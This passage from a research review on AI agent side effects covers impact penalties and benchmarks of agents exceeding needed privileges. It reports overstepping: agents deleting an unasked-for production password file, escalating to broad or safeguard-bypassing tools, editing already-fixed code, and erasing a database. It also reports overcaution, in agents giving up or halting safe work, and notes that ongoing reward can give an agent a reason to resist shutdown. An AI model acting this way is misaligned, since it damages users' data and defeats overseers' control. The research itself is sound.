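to the agent's extra reward, which is an average over future tasks multiplied by a weight. Taking the larger of the two numbers means that the agent gets no credit for making a future task easier than it would have been by default. With γ = 0.9:

| What the agent did | n | n′ | γ^n | γ^max(n, n′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the task as it was | 3 | 3 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Made the task slower | 5 | 3 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
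| Made the task impossible | ∞ | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Stopped someone else from making it impossible | 3 | ∞ | 0.729 | 0 |

The last row is the sushi example. If the reward were γ^n with no baseline, the agent would gain 0.729 by taking the dish from the customer, since future tasks might involve it. The baseline reduces this gain to zero. In environments without randomness, the method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

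The main experiment used puzzles in which the agent collects coins and may push boxes in ways it can't undo. Collecting a coin is itself irreversible, so after the first coin, an agent rewarded only for reversibility had no reason to avoid other irreversible moves. In the puzzle with two boxes, it caused two side effects per episode, as many as an agent with no extra reward. The exact future-task method caused none. A neural-network approximation of it caused 0.53 per episode in that puzzle and 1.04 in one with three boxes, where the exact method ran out of memory. In the sushi restaurant, the baseline reduced the approximate method's interference from 0.64 to 0.05 cases per episode.

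### A penalty on runs A to D

Necessity compares a run with other runs that reach the goal, while an inaction baseline compares it with a run that doesn't. A simple penalty shows how far apart the two comparisons can be. Suppose the company values the corrected address at $10. It prices impact at a tenth of a cent per exposed record and $1 per deletion, plus the money spent. A run r with impact I(r) then scores

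10 − λ · I(r) if it corrects the address, and −λ · I(r) if it doesn't.

Doing nothing has no impact and scores 0. In world 1, where the narrow tool works, the scores are:

| Run | Impact | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.011 | 10.00 | 9.99 | 9.89 | −1 |
| B | 50.01 | 5.00 | −40.01 | −490.10 | −50,000 |
| C | 1.021 | 9.90 | 8.98 | −0.21 | −1,011 |
| D | 50,054 | −4,995.40 | −50,044 | −500,530 | −50,053,990 |
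| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any positive weight, the penalty ranks the four runs A, C, B, D. As with any positive weights, the highest-ranked sufficient run is never excessive. Run A ranks above doing nothing until λ reaches 10/0.011, or about 909. In world 2, run A fails, and C ranks first until λ reaches about 9.8. Above that, the agent leaves the address wrong.

The penalty of a single run is much less informative. Run C has an impact of 1.021 in both worlds, but it is excessive in world 1 and not in world 2. Any cut-off therefore misjudges C in one of the two worlds, so a low penalty doesn't prove that a run was necessary. Run B has an impact of 50.01 but is not excessive in world 2, so a high penalty doesn't prove excess. The impacts are the same in both worlds because doing nothing has the same result in both. Whether the narrow tool works affects only which other runs would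 have succeeded.

This penalty also gives the comparison a better chance of separating the runs than most published penalties would, because it uses footprints, while they compare states of the world. All four runs in world 1 end with the same table, so a measure of the final state would give them the same penalty, for the one change the employee asked for. Measuring at every step can register the empty table in the middle of run D, but not the records that the agent could have damaged in run B but didn't.

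### What the comparison with inaction adds

If only the export and reimport still work, run D is not excessive, but its score can still help decide whether to carry it out. At λ = 1, D scores 10 − 50,054 = −50,044. Doing nothing scores zero, so the agent should leave the address wrong. If the correction is worth $100,000 to the company because a patient's medicine ships tonight, D scores $49,946 more than doing nothing.

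This is proportionality in the narrow sense, written as an inequality in which the task's value must exceed λ times the impact. It works only if someone has set the exchange rate between value and impact. The $10, the $100,000 and the price of a deletion are invented, and with other prices D could pass the test for an ordinary correction or fail it for the medicine.

Researchers also disagree about what the weight λ stands for. Lindner and colleagues note that it generally has to convert units of impact into units of reward. Turner and colleagues describe it loosely as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be misspecified. A company could be sure it specified the task correctly and still care a great deal about its records, so a weight chosen for one purpose may be wrong for the other.

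An agent that finds the highest-scoring available run meets both requirements under the company's weights. But to find it, the agent has to search the same set of runs that must be searched to establish necessity. A reviewer who has only one run and its penalty can check whether the run was better than doing nothing.

### Objections and replies

Doing nothing can be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent is driving a car on a motorway, inaction probably means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that, with inaction as the baseline, an agent driving on a winding road oddly gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. Their 2020 paper argues that a baseline needn't be safe, because it represents what happens by default and is used to filter out outcomes that the agent didn't cause. This is a good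 answer for an agent that hasn't started yet, but a poor one for an agent whose own actions have made stopping dangerous, as after the wipe in run D.

A designer can choose a different default, such as following the road, but someone has to work one out for each kind of task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Kosoy, which compares the agent with one that always delegates to a human. Kosoy meant this as a standard for performance rather than impact, but stopping and handing over to a human seems a more sensible default for an office agent than doing nothing.

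To prevent offsetting, Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping inaction from the start as the baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, so that it loses reward by restoring the wrong address. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent this may also outweigh harm done after the task is finished. Some tasks also have no finished state, and an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues would rather work out which effects follow causally from the goal and discourage the agent only from undoing those. This requires a causal map of the environment, and they leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a distinct goal.

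A more basic complaint is that the size of an effect is a poor guide to whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one allows the toxic waste. Similarly, a penalty based on the number of files deleted is higher for deleting ten temporary files than for deleting the only copy of the production passwords. Attainable utility preservation can include goals that reflect what people value, but the designer then has to choose those goals well, which impact measures were supposed to avoid.

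In some environments, almost any action changes a great deal. If moving around changes next month's weather, every action seems to have a huge impact compared with doing nothing. The penalty on impact then either keeps the agent from acting at all or has too small a weight to restrain it. Describing the world in less detail helps somewhat. Lindner and colleagues also suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two specific histories, though in 2021 they knew of no measure that did so.

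Finally, the weight, λ, is hard to set. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of useful values may be narrow. If it is, lowering λ by a fixed step can skip that range, so the agent goes from doing nothing to doing harm.

### Penalties on language-model agents

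A recent method adjusts the weight while the agent is working. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language models. One model proposes several actions and gives each a utility U(s, a). Weaker models act as overseers and give each action a score q_i(s, a). The system then picks the action with the highest value of

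U(s, a) − λ · Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a_0)|,

where a_0 is a cautious baseline action. The overseers' scores replace the attainable rewards, which nobody could calculate for a real mailbox or code repository.

After each step, the system adds η(ℓ − α) to the weight λ, where η is the step size, ℓ is the loss from that step and α is the target rate of violations. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a step with no violation and a loss of 0 lowers it by 0.01. Nine steps without a violation cancel one violation, so the violation rate settles near one in ten.

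Overman and Bayati prove that this keeps the long-run rate at or below the target. The proof relies on the fact that a large enough λ always makes the baseline win. If there are finitely many states and actions and every other action has a positive penalty, the threshold is the largest value of

(U(s, a) − U(s, a_0)) / penalty(s, a).

The same division gave 909 for run A. The guarantee also assumes the baseline action causes no loss, so the objection about dangerous inaction applies here too.

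One of their experiments used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which the player can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was whichever action involved the fewest ethical violations. The table gives averages over ten runs of one game.

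| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15% target, the agent committed about two-fifths fewer violations than it did without a penalty, and its reward was not visibly lower. Stricter targets did reduce reward. Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations in separate calls, so the rates omit any it failed to recognize. Overman and Bayati also tested the method on coding tasks where they had sometimes told the agent to insert a security flaw, and the share of flawed patches again stayed close to the targets.

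The loss in the game experiment comes closer than the penalty to measuring whether a violation was necessary. It is the number of violations in the chosen action minus the smallest number in any action available at that step, so it is zero when the agent picks the action with the fewest violations, even if every option is bad. But that action may not help the player reach the goal. If a player must steal a key to finish a quest but could walk away instead, the theft counts as avoidable. If "do nothing" were one of the available actions, this loss would mostly compare the chosen action with inaction.

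*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports how a penalty for harm affected language-model agents that granted each other favours outside the intended workflow. The penalty was a lower score and repeated feedback about harm, with no baseline state. Some agents kept helping but in safer ways, such as granting narrower permissions. Others stopped making changes, in one case even though the favour was safe. These individual examples don't show how often each reaction occurs, but both match the address example, where a moderate weight favours run A and a very high weight favours leaving the address wrong.

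Other recent work on agents' side effects doesn't use an impact measure. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions POLAR, a system that blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. The benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) checks each trace for changes that the user didn't authorize, much like Qu and colleagues' test for overeager actions.

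## How often do current agents use more than they need, and what reduces it?

Current agents often use more than they need, at least in tests where researchers have provided a way to do the task with less. The rates vary widely between models, can rise sharply when a tool fails, and depend on which alternatives the researchers count. On one benchmark, the model Kimi K2.5 used an unnecessarily broad tool in 18% of runs by one count and 87% of the same runs by another.

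### Broad tools where a narrow one would do

A test can reliably measure excess only if its tasks are sure to be achievable with less. ToolPrivBench guarantees this in all 544 of its tasks, each of which has three narrow and three broad simulated tools, because every narrow tool succeeds by its second call. Yang and colleagues also checked that the narrow tools could plausibly succeed. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, judged from each tool's description whether it could do the whole task alone, and a tool passed only if both agreed it could. Two people with experience in AI safety then reviewed the remaining tasks, and a third helped settle disagreements.

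An agent has up to five turns per task. Its score is the share of tasks in which it uses a broad tool before trying all three narrow ones. Of the eleven models tested, six scored above 30%. The small open model Qwen3-8B was worst, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 scored below 10%.

The models used broad tools too early more often when those tools carried extra authority than when they affected more users or resources. Qwen3.5-397B did so in 42.4% of the tasks where the broad tools carried more authority, 45.7% of those where they bypassed a safeguard, and 13.1% of those where they affected more users or resources than the task required. Tasks about servers and cloud infrastructure had some of the highest rates. Yang and colleagues suspect that powerful commands look like a normal response to trouble in those tasks, but they didn't test this explanation.

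### What a failed call changes

GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 of the 544 tasks. It switched to a broad tool after trying one narrow tool in another 13 tasks, and after trying two in another 35. Yang and colleagues think repeated failures reduce a model's confidence in narrow tools.

Part of the rise would happen anyway, because the agent runs out of narrow tools to try. An agent that picked at random among its untried tools would choose a broad one 50% of the time at first, 60% after one narrow tool had failed and 75% after two, so chance alone would raise the rate by half. But GPT-5.2's rate rose at least sevenfold, from 0.9% at the first choice to at least 2.4% at the second and at least 6.7% at the third. The last two figures are minimums because some runs had already ended.

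*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, an experiment from October 2026, tested the effect of failures by running the same tasks with tools that always worked. Qwen3-8B used a broad tool in 8.1% of tasks in that version. When the first call to each narrow tool failed, it used a broad tool too early in 56.6% of tasks. The figures for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B were 6.1% and 63.4%. Most of the excess in these two models was therefore a reaction to errors. A third model, Llama-3.1-8B, had the same rate in both versions. The experiment didn't include this comparison for the larger commercial models.

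ToolPrivBench makes escalation unusually tempting because narrow tools always fail on the first call and broad tools never do. Outside the benchmark, administrator tools can time out too.

The October experiment also counted broad calls that an agent makes after trying each narrow tool once, when a retry would still have worked. The published score excludes these calls.

| Model | Broad tool too early, June test | Broad tool too early, October test | Any broad tool, October test | Completed with narrow tools only, October test |
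|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |

In hindsight, the "any broad tool" column is the right one, because a narrow run was still available every time. The late switches are easier to defend if we judge the agent by what it could have known, since three tools failing in a row could mean that something they all depend on is down. But the error messages describe temporary faults, and an agent with two turns left could have used one to retry.

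The last column shows that a low rate of excess doesn't always mean good work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the tasks by any route. It usually tried each narrow tool once, got three errors, and then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately left the more powerful tools alone. Such a run isn't excessive, but the user still has to find another way to do the task.

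The two tests' results differ most for Llama-3.1-8B. In the October runs, it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist, which ended the run before the model could escalate. The settings, the order of the tools and the software serving the models also differed between the tests, so a difference of a few points between two models in either column means little.

### Deletions nobody asked for

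Qu and colleagues studied coding agents that do more than the user asked. Their task generator, OverEager-Gen, accepts a task only if an agent can complete it without triggering a *trap*, a rule that detects a specific forbidden action, such as deleting a certain file. It also runs a cautious, a moderate and an overeager scripted agent on each task, and requires the cautious one to trigger fewer traps than the overeager one. This second check rejected none of the 505 candidate tasks, and the generator dropped only five, all duplicates.

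In the folder-tidying task described earlier, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files, including the only copy of the production passwords, although only two were rubbish. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the password file. The folder ended up without rubbish, so a test that checked only task success would have passed these runs.

The full benchmark has 500 tasks, and Qu and colleagues collected about 7,500 runs. Three of the models ran inside all four products, which allows comparison between products. The table gives the share of runs that triggered at least one trap.

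| Agent product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to permissions, since OpenHands asks before it continues and the other three products are more permissive. This explanation is plausible, but the products differ in many other ways, and no experiment switched the asking on and off within one product. The asking didn't visibly reduce the number of completed tasks. The OpenHands figures also leave out runs that timed out.

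Agents also overstepped less often when the request stated what they were allowed to touch. Qu and colleagues tested this on a smaller set of 76 tasks, each written in two versions that differed only in whether they included such a statement. When it was left out, the share of tasks in which Claude Code overstepped rose from 0% to 17.1% (13 tasks) with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7. They conclude that a benchmark that spells out the limits mostly tests whether an agent can follow them rather than whether it can infer them.

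The effect is probably smaller than 17 points for requests in general. When Qu and colleagues varied four other features at the same time across all 500 tasks, the difference between stated and unstated limits shrank to 2.6 points for GLM-4.6. Results on the small set are also unstable, since MiniMax's rate without the statement fell from 21.1% to 6.6% in a repetition.

These rates measure breaches of a scope that someone wrote for each task, which isn't the same as excess. In the tidying task, the breach is also excess, because a run that deletes only the rubbish deletes three fewer files and still tidies the folder. In another task, an agent might read one private file without permission when the permitted method involves opening forty ordinary files. That breaches the scope, but neither method has a smaller footprint than the other.

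Qu and colleagues' scoring program also flags somewhat too many runs. Two people re-examined 50 runs, 25 of which the program had flagged. They upheld 19 of the flags and found no breach that the program had missed. Qu and colleagues trace the six false alarms to one category of task, in which the rule could fire on an empty folder. In one repetition of the experiment, that category supplied about 18% of Claude Code's flagged runs. But nine of the 24 categories never produced a flagged run, and the program can't detect a forbidden change that the agent makes through a remote service outside the log.

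### Repairs to code that already works

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of tasks whose goal had already been reached, the only kind an agent can complete by doing nothing. They took 200 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of problems in open-source Python projects, and applied the maintainers' own fix before the agent started. The project's tests for the bug then pass, so the agent doesn't need to change any code. If the footprint includes the number of changed lines, the smallest sufficient number is known to be exactly zero.

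The benchmark, FixedBench, counts any edit to working code as unnecessary but ignores changes to tests, comments and documentation. It also rightly ignores reading, because an agent has to read the code to find out that someone has already fixed it.

Five models made unnecessary edits in 35–65% of the tasks, even though the tools for running the tests were ready and the latest entry in the project's history was the fix itself. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the history and the prepared tools, Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 35% to 50%. Giving the agent a test that showed the bug was gone lowered the rate only a little, to about 27%.

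To find out why, Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the actions in Sonnet 4.6's traces into categories. The runs that left the code unchanged looked at the project's history about twice as often as the others (63.8% against 31.4%), and more of them tried to reproduce the bug before editing anything. Among the runs with unnecessary edits, 87.1% fixed a similar problem instead of the reported one, and 47.1% contained a change that didn't alter what the code does. These percentages are rough, since GPT-5.4 agreed only partly with people who classified 50 of the traces by hand.

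Some of those fixes to similar problems may have improved the code, and a maintainer might welcome a few of them. FixedBench treats them as unnecessary because nobody asked for them, which is reasonable for an agent working through a queue of bug reports without supervision.

### Telling the agent that it may do nothing

The wording of the task changed FixedBench's results more than anything else Gloaguen and colleagues tried. Changing the instruction shifted GPT-5.4 mini's rate of unnecessary edits by as much as 52 points, while asking the model to think harder lowered it by about four points, which is within the margin of error.

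| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6, unnecessary edits | GPT-5.4 mini, unnecessary edits |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is gone, say so and change nothing | 19.5% | 11.5% |

The last two instructions both direct the agent to look for the bug first, and Sonnet 4.6 found that the bug was gone about equally often under each (79.5% and 81.0% of runs). But it edited the code much more often under the third than under the last. It seems that knowing an edit was unnecessary wasn't enough to stop the model, and it also needed to be told that leaving the code alone counted as success. The last instruction didn't reduce the share of real bugs that the models fixed in the ordinary version of the benchmark.

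Allowing agents to make no changes did do harm when the code already contained a wrong or incomplete fix. Gloaguen and colleagues applied such fixes in 150 tasks, so the agent still had work to do. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 changed nothing in 70.7% of these tasks, and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. When the instruction allowed them to make no changes, the figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. The models rarely repaired the code under either instruction. With the report alone, Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 8.7% of the tasks, compared with 27.3% when it started from the original code.

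Sonnet 4.6 left half-fixed code alone about as often as fully fixed code (70.7% and 65.0%). The two groups contain different tasks, so these rates are only roughly comparable. They suggest that the model was poor at telling the two situations apart, and that the instruction mainly made it less active in both. An agent told to use less may leave out work that the task needs.

### Instructions and labels for tools

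The simplest remedy for agents choosing between tools is an instruction to follow least privilege. Yang and colleagues wrote one that tells the agent to use the tool with the fewest permissions, avoid elevated tools unless it really needs them, and retry or try similar tools after a failure. They found that it helped, but less so once lower-permission tools had started to fail.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* compared this instruction with showing the agent how powerful each tool is. The experiment comes from a group that includes Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, who had proposed elastic least privilege. It added a label to the end of every tool's description, such as "write, cost 3/10" or "administer, cost 9/10". Nothing enforced the labels, and agents faced no penalty for choosing a tool with a high score. Eight models ran all 544 ToolPrivBench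 tasks with the labels, with the instruction, with both and with neither. In a fifth condition, the labels gave the tools' typical response times instead, to test whether any extra text would have the same effect.

Labels alone reduced early use of broad tools in every model where this was frequent enough to measure. The rate fell from 38.4% to 19.1% for Qwen3.5-397B and from 18.0% to 5.5% for Kimi K2.5. The response-time labels didn't measurably reduce the rate for any model, and they raised it by 12 percentage points for DeepSeek-v3.2.

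But much of this improvement came from agents switching to the broad tool later. In one task, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. With no help, it tried one narrow tool, got an error and switched to a broad one. With labels, it tried all three narrow tools, got an error from each and then switched to the same broad tool. By then, ToolPrivBench no longer counted the switch as overuse. With both labels and instruction, it retried the first narrow tool after the error, and the call worked.

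The share of tasks an agent completes using only narrow tools is a better measure, because the agent can't raise it by escalating late or giving up.

| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.8% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
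| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 51.8% |

By this measure, labels alone helped most models only a little, and the instruction helped considerably more. Combining labels with the instruction worked best for five models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the instruction alone. Llama got worse with every remedy because it called nonexistent tools more often.

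The instruction advises the agent to retry, and a retry always works in ToolPrivBench, which gives the instruction an advantage unrelated to restraint. That probably explains why it also raised the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed by any route, from 19.9% to 32.0%. If a narrow tool were really broken, the same advice would only lead to extra calls.

The effects on completion were otherwise mixed. Labels lowered completion by about five points for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B and raised it by ten for DeepSeek-v3.2. Labels and instruction together lowered it by about five points for Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, a modest loss compared with their gains of 25 and 32 points in tasks completed using only narrow tools.

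The cost labels in this experiment were unusually accurate. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote them from the tools' names and descriptions without knowing which tools the benchmark considered broad, yet in every task they perfectly separated the broad tools from the narrow ones. A company labelling its own tools would make mistakes, but in a small trial with 100 tasks and two models, most of the effect remained when 30% of the tools had random costs. This suggests that some honest errors are tolerable, but also that agents may follow a wrong label, so nobody who might want to mislead an agent should be able to write its labels.

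### Training agents to use less

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach it to choose narrow tools. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after AgentAlign, a safety training method for agents. On a benchmark of malicious requests, the first model's harm score fell from 67.4% to 10.5% and the second's from 41.9% to 6.7%. But the rate of early broad-tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in the first model, and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the second. This makes sense, because a model has no reason to refuse a harmless request, such as correcting a manager's name in a staff database.

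Yang and colleagues therefore trained three small Qwen3 models specifically to choose narrow tools. The models first imitated 1,994 example runs in which a larger model compared the tools' permissions and kept using the narrow ones after temporary errors. They then practised on about 1,200 further tasks, with the rewards described earlier. Yang and colleagues tried skipping the examples with only one model, which learned nothing because its reward collapsed to almost zero.

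After training, Qwen3-8B used a broad tool too early in 27.0% of ToolPrivBench tasks, down from 64.9%. The best of the three trained models, a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons before it acts, did so in 18.9%. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics fell by at most two points, and scores on a test of tool selection fell by at most 3.3.

The test tasks weren't in the training set, but they follow the same script, so a model can do well by learning to call everything twice. The reported rate also ignores late escalations, and training gave a small positive reward for those, so some of the gain may again come from models delaying escalation rather than avoiding it. Yang and colleagues don't report how many ToolPrivBench tasks the trained models completed.

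*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (August 2026) tested how well such training carries over. Its tasks run in real containers and services instead of scripted replies. Each one comes with a reference solution and an "envelope", which sets how much authority the task needs in six respects: changing things, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting many targets and leaving lasting effects. A program rates each action from 0 to 1 in every respect, both before the action and from its observed results. The excess of a run is

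Δ = max(z − z_req, 0),

calculated separately for each respect, where z is the highest rating that any action in the run reached and z_req is the envelope. In a task that asks the agent to read a bug report and suggest a patch, for example, any write is excess. Taking the highest rating has a drawback, because an agent that reads one secret file without need and an agent that reads twenty of them one by one get the same z. The reward does add a limited penalty for excess at each step, which partly makes up for this.

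The experiment trained one 4-billion-parameter model on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. The share of runs that completed the task with sufficient evidence and without excess rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. Most of this gain came from tasks that the model used to fail. Of the 988 additional good runs, at most 109 can have come from removing excess in runs that already succeeded. Successful runs with excess authority fell from 4.6% of all runs to 0.8%. These figures describe the best of three training attempts. On a smaller set of test tasks, the chosen model scored 97.6% and the other two about 86%.

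The training barely changed the rate of early broad-tool use on ToolPrivBench, which was 45.2% before and 45.0% after. Adding a least-privilege instruction lowered the rate to 37.9% for the trained model and 41.2% for the untrained one. Training on another 400 tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench's failures and convenient shortcuts, lowered the rate to 38.1% without the instruction and 26.7% with it. Completed tasks rose from 514 to 533 of 544, so the model wasn't just doing less.

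A model that had become nearly perfect at staying within what it needed in one set of tasks was no better than before at avoiding a broad tool after an error. It improved when its training included that situation. This result is for one small model, and larger ones may generalize better, but a company that trains an agent on its own systems shouldn't assume that the agent will show the same restraint with tools added later.

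### Agents whose alternatives nobody prepared

Apart from the breaches of scope, all these rates measure how often an agent fails to take a smaller way of doing a task when one exists. The share of a working agent's runs that are excessive also depends on how often a smaller way exists. Suppose an agent uses a broad tool in 30% of the tasks where a narrow one would do, and in all the tasks where only a broad one works. If a narrow tool is enough for 90% of a company's requests, 37% of the runs will contain a broad call, and about 73% of those runs will be excessive. If a narrow tool is enough for only 20% of another company's requests, 86% of the runs will contain a broad call, but only about 7% of those will be excessive. The second company has more broad calls in its logs but far less excess, although the agent behaves the same way at both.

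How often tools fail matters just as much. If only one task in 100 involved the kind of failure ToolPrivBench simulates, Qwen3-8B's rate would be about 8.6% instead of 56.6%. FixedBench's rates apply only to bug reports that someone has already resolved. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a study in which up to 49% of reports were duplicates, but a duplicate may arrive before anyone has fixed the bug.

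A deployed agent may also do worse than these tests suggest. ToolPrivBench gives the agent a list of six tools that includes the narrow ones, each with a plain description. In ordinary work, the agent may have hundreds of tools, or a command line where it has to write the narrow command itself, and it can fail to notice the narrower option at all. The agent that erased PocketOS's database had no list of milder fixes to choose from.

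The studies also count how many runs involved excess, not how large the excess was. FixedBench counts an unnecessary one-line edit and an unnecessary rewrite of three files as one failure each, and ToolPrivBench doesn't distinguish a tool that reaches twice as many records as necessary from one that reaches 50,000 times as many. An agent with a low failure rate could still cause most of a company's avoidable exposure if its few failures are large.

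Finally, the models change faster than the tests. The October experiment used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write its labels, but the newest Claude model whose choices it measured was Sonnet 4.6. The low rates of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on ToolPrivBench are also weak evidence that stronger models have less of this problem, because Sonnet 4.6's restraint in choosing tools was a poor guide to how it behaved with files. It had the highest rate of overstepping in Qu and colleagues' comparison when it ran inside Claude Code, and it edited working code in about a third of FixedBench's tasks.
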